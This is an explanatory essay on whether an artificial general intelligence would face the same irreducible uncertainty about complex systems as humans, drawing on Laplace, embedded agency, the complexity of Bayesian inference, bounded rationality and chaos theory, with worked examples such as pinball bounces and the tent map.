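# Whether an artificial general intelligence would face the same irreducible uncertainty about complex systems as humans

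## The question and the kinds of uncertainty it involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that humans can do. Much of that work is predicting things like whether it will rain on Saturday, whether a bank will fail, or how a colleague will take bad news. People make these predictions imperfectly, and researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from the limits of the human brain and how much from the world itself. A better mind could reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

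Those who expect an AGI to face the same uncertainty as humans reason roughly as follows. The world holds far more detail than any mind can store or process, so every agent, artificial or human, has to think with a simplified picture, and what the picture leaves out can change the outcome. This matters most for a complex system, one of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out from the parts individually. A watch has many parts but isn't complex in this sense, because anyone who understands its gears can work out how it behaves. An AGI might understand linear systems better than people do, since effects in those systems are proportional to their causes and add up, so a small omission makes a small error. But it would remain uncertain about the weather, societies and other minds, as people do.

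Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, comes close to this position. He writes that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess. Most decisions, however, concern societies, people, the weather, markets or ecosystems, whose future he calls "intrinsically uncertain". He argues that extra reasoning about these brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. His distinction doesn't quite match the one between linear and nonlinear systems, since chess is not linear. He uses the point to argue that fears of an all-powerful AI are exaggerated. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a chapter of lecture notes, states more bluntly that some processes have outcomes nobody can find without running through the steps, and that AGI agents face these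 "the same way humans do". Grigoryan treats this as a constraint on any agent, not as a reason to think AGI impossible.

### Laplace's intellect

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the opposing view in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that was able to analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past.

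Laplace had astronomy in mind. People had once taken comets for signs of divine anger. Then Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759, a forecast Laplace counts as verified. Laplace saw no reason why the rest of nature should differ. He wrote that the path of a molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the two seem different only because of our ignorance.

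Laplace did not think that people could become the intelligence he imagined. He wrote that science leads the human mind toward it, but that the mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from it. So he would have accepted that any real mind stays uncertain, which is half of the modern claim. His essay leaves open how much closer a better mind than ours could get.

The imagined intelligence can predict without uncertainty only if three conditions hold. The present state of the world must fully determine the next one, the intelligence must know the present state and the laws completely, and it must be able to carry out the calculation. Each condition that fails introduces a different kind of uncertainty.

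### Chance, ignorance and unfinished calculation

If the present does not determine the future, some uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves. Radioactive decay is an example. Physicists can measure an isotope's half-life, the time within which each of its atoms has a one-in-two chance of decaying. But on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, however closely they examine it.

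Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. For example, the recipient of an unopened letter does not know what it says, though the sender does. The words are already fixed, so the recipient can end the uncertainty by opening the envelope.

Another kind is computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what one already knows but that one lacks the time or computing power to work out. The trillionth digit of pi is an example. Anyone who knows the definition of pi has, in a sense, all the information needed to find that digit. But a person with pencil and paper should still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, because the calculation would take longer than a lifetime. A large computer with a good program can remove this uncertainty, but measuring the world can't, unless that includes looking up someone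 else's calculation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent free of this last kind of uncertainty. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he always knows what picture a series of button presses will produce. A player who can't hold the whole game in his head has both kinds of uncertainty, and every human and every machine is in that position with respect to the actual world.

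Writers on machine learning usually work with only two categories of uncertainty, and often define epistemic uncertainty as the kind one can get rid of and aleatoric as the kind one can't. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes that definition. In its most-cited version, by Kendall and Gal in 2017, epistemic uncertainty is whatever enough data would explain away. But the kind of data matters. Suppose two switches always move together and a lamp lights when they do. Whoever wired the lamp knows which switch works it, so an observer's uncertainty about this is epistemic. A million more observations of the same sort would not reduce that uncertainty, but moving one switch alone would end it. The paper therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more samples remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

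Computational uncertainty also doesn't fit the definition, because in the case of pi no data are missing. This distinction is the most useful one for the question about AGI. Faster thinking directly reduces computational uncertainty. It helps with epistemic uncertainty indirectly, because a better thinker learns more from the same data and chooses better experiments, but someone still has to open the envelope. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the atom.

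Heylighen's reasons for calling complex systems intrinsically uncertain mix different kinds of uncertainty. He lists chance, nonlinear dynamics, mutual dependence, incomplete information and the constant appearance of novelties. He argues, for example, that no system, however intelligent, could predict who will commit which crime at which moment, because no reliable and accessible data exist about people's feelings and circumstances from one moment to the next. The uncertainty in this example comes more from missing information than from chance. More data would reduce it, though the argument does not establish by how much.

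### What "the same uncertainty" could mean

The claim that an AGI would face the same uncertainty as humans could mean that it would face the same kinds of uncertainty, that it would be uncertain to the same degree, or that humans and machines share the same limit, a best possible forecast that no agent can improve on. It is easy to mistake an argument for one of these claims for an argument for another.

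An example from Laplace shows how observers can have the same kind of uncertainty in different amounts. Of three urns, A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw a ball from C. An observer who knows nothing more gives black a probability of one third, one who knows that A is white gives it one half, and one who knows that A and B are both white is certain of black. The first two observers have the same kind of uncertainty about which urn holds the black balls, since each lacks a fact about the urns' contents, but the first has three possible urns to consider and the second has two. Laplace used the example to explain why people with different information hold different opinions, and it also applies to a person and a machine. Both can have an incomplete picture of the world while one picture is much more complete than the other. An argument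 that every agent must simplify therefore supports the claim that an artificial general intelligence would face the same kinds of uncertainty as humans, but it doesn't by itself show that the amount would be the same.

The ceiling, meaning the best forecast anyone could make, is also separate from how uncertain a particular forecaster is. If an atom has a half-life of one hour, a physicist who knows the isotope will put the chance of decay within the hour at one half. A novice who doesn't know it might say nine tenths, and would lose money to the physicist over many such bets. They differ in how uncertain they are, or should be, but the best forecast available to either is one half, and no machine will improve on it. With the urns, the ceiling is certainty. A human expert might be close to the ceiling in one field and far below it in another, and we can't tell which fields are which from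 the idea of simplification.

How much uncertainty an AGI would face also depends a good deal on what counts as AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines it as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. That definition nearly guarantees that an AGI would predict about as well as people, at least at first. Even so, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, and they list advantages that grow with computing power: speed, working memory, and the ability to copy a system along with everything it has learned.

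The harder test is superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at cognitive work but still subject to physical law. Definitions differ in how capable it must be. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, allow it arbitrarily large amounts of computation and memory within the laws of physics. This extreme version is useful for finding limits because any limit on it also applies to every weaker system. They argue that chaos imposes such limits.

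Genewein and colleagues also conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Their list of limits includes the speed of light, the finite precision of measurement, the time that real experiments take, problems that require too much computation, and questions that no procedure can decide. They caution that it is hard to tell from such limits whether any particular capability is out of reach, a point that defenders of the claim tend to overlook. Bounds on computation, for instance, often describe the worst case, and approximate methods frequently do well with a small fraction of that computation.

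### Irreducible for whom, about what, and for how long

Irreducible uncertainty is uncertainty that remains however much one learns or computes. Whether any remains depends on who is predicting, what they are asked to predict, and how far ahead.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can depend on the agent, as a coin toss shows. Most people treat the toss as pure chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who fully knew the coin's physical state could arguably predict the result better than chance, which would turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) concludes more generally that the two are not "absolute notions" and that changing the setting can turn one into the other. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise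 notes that a model that tracks more variables can sometimes explain what a simpler model has to treat as noise.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the error that a poor model leaves behind. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school that counts this error as irreducible, because more data will not remove it while the model stays the same, and another that counts it as reducible, because one can choose a better model. The second view seems more useful for comparing humans with AGI. When a human forecaster calls something irreducible noise, the claim is relative to the forecaster's model, and an AGI might use a different one. On standard quantum mechanics, however, no richer model can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, so that uncertainty is irreducible for any forecaster.

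Uncertainty about a complex system depends as much on the question asked as on the agent trying to answer it. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. The motion of its molecules is extremely complicated, yet the gas as a whole obeys a short law, pV = nRT, which relates its pressure p and volume V to the amount of gas n and the temperature T through a constant R. Describing the air by these few large-scale variables instead of by its molecules is an example of coarse-graining. The essay infers that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. This inference is too strong, because the gas law answers a question about pressure but doesn't help predict where a given molecule will be in one minute. A good part of the dispute about societies is over which of the questions people care about can be answered with large-scale variables,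 as pressure can, and which depend on details, as the position of a molecule does.

Predictability also depends on how far ahead one is forecasting. A forecaster can often tell whether it will rain within the hour, but for a given day next year can only give the usual frequency of rain at that season. The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast of a system's state is no better than a guess from its long-run statistics. For weather, it lies somewhere between an hour and a year, and calling the weather unpredictable is accurate only for times beyond it.

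A claim that something is irreducibly uncertain can be checked once it specifies which events are being predicted, how far ahead, and what data and computer the predictor has. For example, "No agent can do better than even odds on whether this atom will decay within its half-life" is definite and, on standard physics, true. "Societies are irreducibly uncertain" is neither true nor false as it stands, because it leaves those details out.

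Two questions remain. The first is which sources of uncertainty apply to every agent, however intelligent. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) proposes two that would hold for any algorithmic agent: the incompleteness of consistent reasoning and the unpredictability that follows from finite precision. It argues that together they prevent such an agent from verifying in every case how far ahead it can predict. The second question is how far above human performance the limits lie, which a proof that a limit exists does not answer. The best human forecasters may already be close to the limit on some forecasts, while on others people and machines could improve for a century without reaching it.

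## Why every agent must simplify

Limited memory and computation are perhaps the sources of uncertainty most likely to affect every agent. An agent is part of the world it tries to predict, so it can't hold a complete copy of that world. Even with a smaller model, working out exactly what the model implies usually takes more computation than any agent has. Every agent therefore needs heuristics, procedures that ignore some of the information or skip part of the calculation to reach an answer with the computation available. This argument mostly holds up, but it doesn't show that simplifying always reduces accuracy or that a machine would have to simplify the way people do, although people often draw these conclusions from it.

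### A model smaller than the world

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who can hold his whole video game in his head, with Emmy, who "is playing real life". Emmy is a small part of the world she is trying to understand. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include her own mind in full detail. That part alone would be as big as her mind, leaving no room for anything else.

This rules out storing the world item by item, but an agent might still store a short description from which the details follow, as the digits of pi follow from its definition. The essay concedes that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the exact starting conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. That agent would have no false beliefs about the laws, but it would have vast computational uncertainty. A small agent must therefore either leave things out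 of its picture of the world or leave some of that picture's implications unexplored.

A real agent will probably also lack the true description. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of candidate models and shifts its trust toward those that predict well. If the true model isn't in the set, one useful guarantee still holds. Suppose the agent starts with 1,024 models that it trusts equally, and its loss on each forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Its total loss will never exceed that of the best model in the set by more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however many forecasts it makes.

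The best model in the set may still be a poor one. *Embedded Agency* lists other problems that can arise when the set doesn't contain the true model: the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match the actual frequencies, and it can misidentify causes. A more capable agent can hold more and better models, which reduces these problems but may not eliminate them.

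### The price of exact reasoning

Suppose an agent wants to reason exactly about which of a city's 300 main streets are congested. To allow for every way the streets might affect each other, it needs a probability for each combination of congested and clear streets. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms by common estimates, so no computer could store that many probabilities.

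A Bayesian network makes the table much smaller by recording only direct dependencies. If each street depends directly on at most three others, it needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination of states those three can be in, and all 300 streets need at most 2,400. The probability of any combination for the whole city is then the product of 300 numbers, one per street. But to find the chance that one street is congested given reports from a few others, the agent still has to take account of all the streets it has no reports about.

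Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this kind of calculation is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the puzzles grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works because a network can encode one of these puzzles.

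For example, suppose a host seats 100 wedding guests at two tables by tossing a coin for each, and certain trios must not all sit at the same table. A network can represent the coin tosses, whether each trio is split up, and whether all of them are. The probability that all the trios are split up is above zero exactly when an acceptable seating exists. An agent that could always calculate such probabilities quickly could therefore always tell quickly whether one exists. Trying every seating would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰. With this method, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more guests in the same time.

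Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probability is NP-hard. The wedding example shows why this is true for estimates that must be within a fixed factor of the true probability. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so it reveals whether an acceptable seating exists.

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij make this point against cognitive scientists who assume that the brain avoids the problem by approximating. They consider an agent looking for the most probable explanation of some evidence. Even finding an explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold is NP-hard, however low the threshold.

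These results describe the worst case, though. Fast exact methods exist for networks whose connections have a simple enough shape. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. It would not work for the wedding, because the coin tosses settle with certainty whether each trio is split up. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from variables that are close to deterministic, and that real randomness makes the calculation easier.

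Kwisthout and colleagues explain the apparent success of approximate methods by arguing that they run fast and do well only on a restricted class of problems. This restriction applies to an AGI as much as to a person, though the two could differ in how many problems they can recognise as belonging to an easy class.

AIXI, the best-known theoretical ideal of a learner, is even further out of reach. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, updates the probability it assigns to each as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial probabilities come from the Solomonoff prior, which one can picture as a universal computer running a program written by coin tosses. A given n-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so simpler environments start with higher probabilities.

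No computer can calculate these weights exactly, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no algorithm can be relied on to settle eventually on AIXI's choice, even if it can revise its answer any number of times. The paper also constructs a nearly optimal version of AIXI whose choices an algorithm can eventually settle on, but the algorithm may never show that its current answer is final.

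AIXI is also outside the world it reasons about, as Alexei is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI doesn't consider worlds that contain another AIXI. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually assume that an AIXI placed directly inside its world would fail, but they haven't proved it. The paper finds both positive and negative results for one such variant. AIXI is good evidence that nobody can build a perfect general predictor, but it provides little evidence about how close a real machine could come on a given question, such as whether a bank will fail.

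### Three accounts of reasoning on a budget

An agent isn't irrational for failing to reason exactly if exact reasoning would take more time or memory than it has. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the study of bounded rationality, meaning good reasoning by an agent with limited time, memory and information. He worked mainly on satisficing, in which an agent takes the first option it finds that meets a preset standard, rather than trying to maximise anything. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price.

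In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian object that Simon's approach, though it describes many real decision-makers well, gives no general rule for how a limited agent should reason. Simon seems to have been vague on purpose. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) mentions a letter in which Simon told the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that he wanted the ambiguity to make people think about alternatives.

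Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is bounded optimality. They start from the classical ideal, an agent that at every instant takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it knows. No such agent exists in any interesting environment, because choosing an action takes time. A chess program might be certain to find the best move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program could first calculate how long to spend on each move, but that calculation also takes time and can be harder than choosing the move.

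Their solution is to optimise the program instead of the individual decision. For a given machine and environment, the bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best of all the programs the machine can run. Computation time needs no separate penalty, because a program that computes for too long acts too late and performs worse.

Griffiths and his colleagues study people using resource rationality, an approach that explicitly accounts for the resources thinking uses. Each computation an agent could run is scored by the expected utility of the action that looks best afterwards, minus the utility lost by running the computation. The resource-rational agent runs the computation with the highest score. In Griffiths's account, bounded rationality means only that the ideal strategy is unavailable and others remain, while bounded optimality means using the best of the remaining strategies.

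### Believing what one hasn't worked out

These accounts concern which calculations to run, but an agent also needs to know what to believe about the ones it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory doesn't help much with this, because it suits only an agent that has already worked out all the consequences of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with an example about a digit of pi. In probability theory, if A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

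Their alternative treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the agent has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive. Its prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer can work out quickly could earn unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

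Suppose the agent prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. A trader who keeps selling these shares collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. The agent can stop this only by moving the price toward 10 cents. If nobody can predict the digits quickly, no trader can exploit a 10-cent price, and 10% is the reasonable probability until someone does the calculation.

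Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm meeting this standard exists, but they call it "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Even so, the standard defines precisely how an agent can be perfectly rational while uncertain about something it could in principle calculate. By this standard, a person who gives a probability of 10% can be reasoning as well as a machine that has calculated the digit. The machine will also run out of computing power at some later digit, and should give 10% from there on.

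### When a simpler rule predicts better

It's natural to think of simplifying as giving up accuracy to save effort. But when a forecaster has little data, a simpler rule can predict better even if effort costs nothing. The reason is the bias-variance trade-off. When someone learns a rule from data, its expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

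Bias is how far off the rule would be on average over many possible data sets. Variance is how much its forecasts would change from one data set to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that the rule's inputs cannot predict, and it stays the same however the forecaster uses the data. Simple rules tend to have more bias and complex rules more variance.

Suppose a café owner wants to forecast next Tuesday's sales. Sales on each day of the week vary around that day's true average with a standard deviation of 20 cups, and the true Tuesday average is 5 cups above the average for the whole week. She could average past Tuesdays or average all past days. Averaging all days gives a bias of 5 cups, but it uses seven times as many observations.

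| Weeks of records | Forecast from | Bias² | Variance | Bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Past Tuesdays | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | All past days | 25 | 14 | 39 |
| 52 | Past Tuesdays | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 52 | All past days | 25 | 1 | 26 |

After four weeks the cruder rule is clearly better, although it leaves out something true and relevant. The Tuesday average becomes the better rule after about 14 weeks.

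Gigerenzer's best-known examples have this structure. One is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person looks only at the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as which one is a capital. In computer comparisons from the 1990s, Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that this rule often predicted new cases at least as well as multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. Regression fitted the known cases more closely, but partly by fitting chance patterns in them. Another example is dividing savings equally among the available funds. This has often matched or beaten portfolios tuned to past returns, because past returns are too few and too noisy to reveal the best mix.

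These cases lack data, and more computing power alone wouldn't give the café owner fifty Tuesdays of sales instead of four. An AGI forecasting financial crises would have the same short list of past crises as an economist, and might also do well with a simple rule. But the simple rule can sometimes be beaten. If the café owner knows roughly how much weekdays differ, she can give the Tuesday average a weight of about one fifth and the overall average the rest, which reduces the 39 in the table to about 34. A better reasoner would find such improvements more often, and might also find information, such as local events, that explains part of the noise.

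Even so, she can gain little more from the same four weeks of sales records. The noise adds 400 to the squared error whichever rule she uses. Her forecast typically misses by about 22 cups with the Tuesday average and 21 with either of the better rules, and it would miss by 20 even if she knew the true averages exactly.

### Different budgets, different shortcuts

Some people in online debates about AI argue that exact solutions to many important problems would take more computation than anyone will ever have, so any general intelligence that works in reasonable time must use heuristics, which produce errors. They go further and conclude that we should expect an AGI to have the usual weaknesses of human reasoning, including its biases and fallacies.

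The first part is right, as existing systems show. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is accurate on many proteins and badly wrong on some, as expected of a method that finds good answers quickly but can't guarantee them. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the best heuristic depends on how much computation the agent can use.

Griffiths gives an example that shows how a bias can come from a small budget. Someone is deciding whether to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, and judges the game by imagining possible outcomes. If fatal outcomes come to mind as often as they would really happen, the person needs about 38 of them to be 99.9% sure of imagining at least one death. (Griffiths's own figure of about 51 corresponds to 99.99%.)

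A quicker method is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. If dying is 1,000 times as bad as surviving a turn is good, more than 99% of the imagined outcomes will be fatal, so the person needs to imagine only one or two before refusing. But the person will also overestimate the chance of rare disasters. Griffiths suggests that this is why people worry too much about plane crashes and sharks.

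If an agent facing the same decision can imagine only 3 outcomes, and imagines them at their true frequencies, it has a 58% chance of never thinking of the bullet. An agent that imagines 10,000 outcomes in the same way will estimate the chance of death at close to one in six, with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. Exaggerating the danger could save the first agent's life, but the second has little to gain from it. If the danger were one in a million, though, even 10,000 samples would miss it 99% of the time, and the second agent would need a shortcut as well.

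How much error is worth tolerating also depends on how much computation it takes to reduce it. Suppose an agent estimates something by averaging n samples, so that its expected squared error is V/n for some constant V, and suppose each sample adds a computational penalty of k in the same units. The total V/n + kn is lowest when n = √(V/k). If more efficient computation makes k a million times smaller, the best number of samples rises by a factor of 1,000 and the expected squared error falls by the same factor, but not to zero.

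An agent with more computational resources sometimes uses a completely different method. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers memorise up to a few hundred sequences of turns, work through intermediate goals such as completing one side, and need around 50 moves. A computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve any position in 20 moves or fewer without intermediate goals. The human method suits a human brain very well because it fits in a short booklet.

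The same paper traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication that machines need not share. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on text that would take more than 5,000 years to read aloud. People have to teach one another through language, whereas one machine can copy what it has learned directly to another. Griffiths expects machines to resemble us most where they face the same limits. A space probe, for example, might have little power and a slow connection to Earth.

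Some human failings may have little to do with limited computation. When Griffiths gave his talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar and fat even after learning that it harms them. Griffiths agreed that his theory doesn't explain every case of poor judgement. An AI could acquire such a failing from its training, for instance by imitating human writing, but different training might remove it.

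## Linear and chaotic systems: what better measurement and computation buy

An agent with enough memory and computing power to do without heuristics would still have to measure the present before it could predict the future, and every measurement contains some error. In some systems this error shrinks over time, while in others it grows until the forecast is useless.

### When ten times the precision gives ten times the accuracy

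A spring is a linear system, so a weight twice as heavy stretches it twice as far, and two weights together stretch it by the sum of what each would alone.

A cooling cup of tea is also close to linear. Suppose the difference between the tea's temperature and the room's halves every 20 minutes. Tea that starts 60 degrees above room temperature will be 15 degrees above it after 40 minutes. If the first thermometer reading is wrong by 1 degree, the 40-minute forecast will be wrong by 0.25 degrees, and if the reading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the forecast will be wrong by 0.025 degrees.

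The tea is a stable system, meaning that errors shrink toward zero over time. In any stable linear system whose rules the agent knows, measuring ten times more accurately makes the forecast ten times more accurate, however far ahead the agent looks.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Greater precision helps much less in other systems. *Predictability*, a long review of the physics of forecasting by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, discusses a simple example called the tent map. The map starts with a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most one half, the map doubles it. If it is larger, the map subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. The same rule then applies to each new number.

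Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784 and so on. By the ninth step, the first sequence is at 0.4 and the second is at 0.912. The initial difference of 0.001 has doubled nine times to 0.512, about half the range.

This is chaos: in a deterministic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, although the motion as a whole stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate of this growth. An initial error δ₀ grows after a time t to about

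error(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

In the tent map the error doubles at every step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Now let Δ be the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for t gives the time for which the forecast stays useful:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is about as large as the system's normal range of variation, this time is the prediction horizon. A forecaster who needs more accuracy has to choose a smaller Δ and can't predict as far ahead.

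Because the formula is logarithmic, making δ₀ ten times smaller always adds the same amount of time to the forecast, (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. For the tent map that is 3.3 steps, whether the forecaster goes from one correct digit to two or from 50 to 51. Ganguly derives the formula as the limit set by finite precision. A superintelligence can reduce δ₀, but λ is a property of the system, and Δ depends on the question.

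### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

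Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. The ball then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface is angled differently by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle to at least 2d/R. After the ball crosses the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, therefore reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Larger starting errors reach the same size sooner:

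| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2.0 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 12.0 |

Improving the measurement from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom makes it a million times more precise but adds fewer than nine predictable bounces. That still raises the total from 3.4 to 12, three and a half times as many. Whether the gain is small depends on what someone could do with the extra bounces.

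AI Impacts also infers a limit to skill at pinball. A reader's comment on the version of the essay posted to the forum LessWrong, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objects that the idealised table has no player, so its unpredictability doesn't show how good a player could become. The essay notes that professionals keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it. An agent that can't predict a chaotic system may still be able to avoid or control it.

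### Why more computation doesn't help much

Measurement, not computing power, limits the pinball forecast. Each bounce loses about 0.7 decimal digits of accuracy, so predicting the ball's path through 1,000 bounces requires knowing its starting position to about 700 more digits than the answer needs. An ordinary laptop can do arithmetic with that many digits almost instantly, but no instrument could measure the starting position that precisely.

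Errors in the calculation or in the laws behave much like errors in the measurement. Boffetta and colleagues demonstrate this with the Lorenz model, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. They computed the same trajectory with coarser and finer time steps. The coarser calculation went wrong earlier, but in both calculations the error grew at the rate set by the Lyapunov exponent. A small mistake in one of the model's constants has nearly the same effect as a small mistake in the starting state.

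Better computation and better theory therefore also extend the horizon logarithmically, but digits are easier to add to a calculation than to a measurement. If a scientist invents a chaotic system and chooses its exact starting point, doubling the number of digits in the calculation roughly doubles how far ahead a computer can follow it. For a real system, once the calculation is more precise than the measurements, further digits barely extend the forecast.

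### How small the starting error can get

Better instruments can reduce measurement error, but Heninger and Johnson list sources of error that would remain: outside forces, since no system is completely isolated; the thermal motion of atoms; and quantum effects.

AI Impacts puts the quantum limit for the pinball at about the width of an atom and concludes that predicting more than 12 bounces is impossible in principle. This is too pessimistic for a ball that heavy. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a momentum. Since momentum is mass times velocity, a heavier object can have both a more precise position and a more precise velocity.

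Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the limit for billiard balls. If a 160 g ball rolls 1 m between collisions at 1 m per second, the unavoidable uncertainty about where it strikes the next ball is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, two million times smaller than an atom. Because the balls are far apart compared with their size, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70, and after 8 collisions nobody can predict which ball will be hit next. On the pinball table, where the factor is five, an error that small would take about 21 bounces to reach 2.4 cm.

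So quantum mechanics alone would allow a forecast of about 21 bounces instead of 12. The thermal motion of atoms at the surfaces of the ball and the disks would probably limit a real forecast to fewer, although cooling the table would help. The argument still holds after this correction, because reducing the error two-millionfold adds only nine bounces.

Quantum uncertainty makes the motion of very light objects unpredictable almost immediately. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that an air molecule's path becomes uncertain by about 18 times the molecule's radius before its first collision. No agent could therefore track the individual molecules in a room, however good its instruments.

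They also apply the idea to the coin toss. The nerve signals that trigger a toss vary in timing by about a millisecond. For a coin 1 cm across, thrown at a typical speed, they calculate that this changes the number of turns by about half a turn, enough to reverse the result. They trace the variation to the random motion of molecules in the nerve cells, and that motion to quantum chance. If they are right, nobody can predict the toss before the hand moves, though someone with a fast camera might be able to once the coin is in the air. They describe this as a plausibility argument and admit that their model of the toss leaves out significant factors.

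### What stays predictable

A forecaster can still know a great deal about what happens beyond the horizon. In the tent map, a typical sequence spends equal time in equal-sized parts of its range. Someone who doesn't know where the sequence is now can still give a 10% chance of finding it between 0.3 and 0.4, and over many such forecasts it will be there 10% of the time.

Simulations can supply these statistics even when they get the particular path wrong. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* explains that a computed path through the Lorenz model stays very close to a true path, but one with a slightly different starting point and slightly different constants, and nobody can tell which ones. The computed path is therefore a good example of how the system behaves, even though it is a poor forecast from the chosen starting point.

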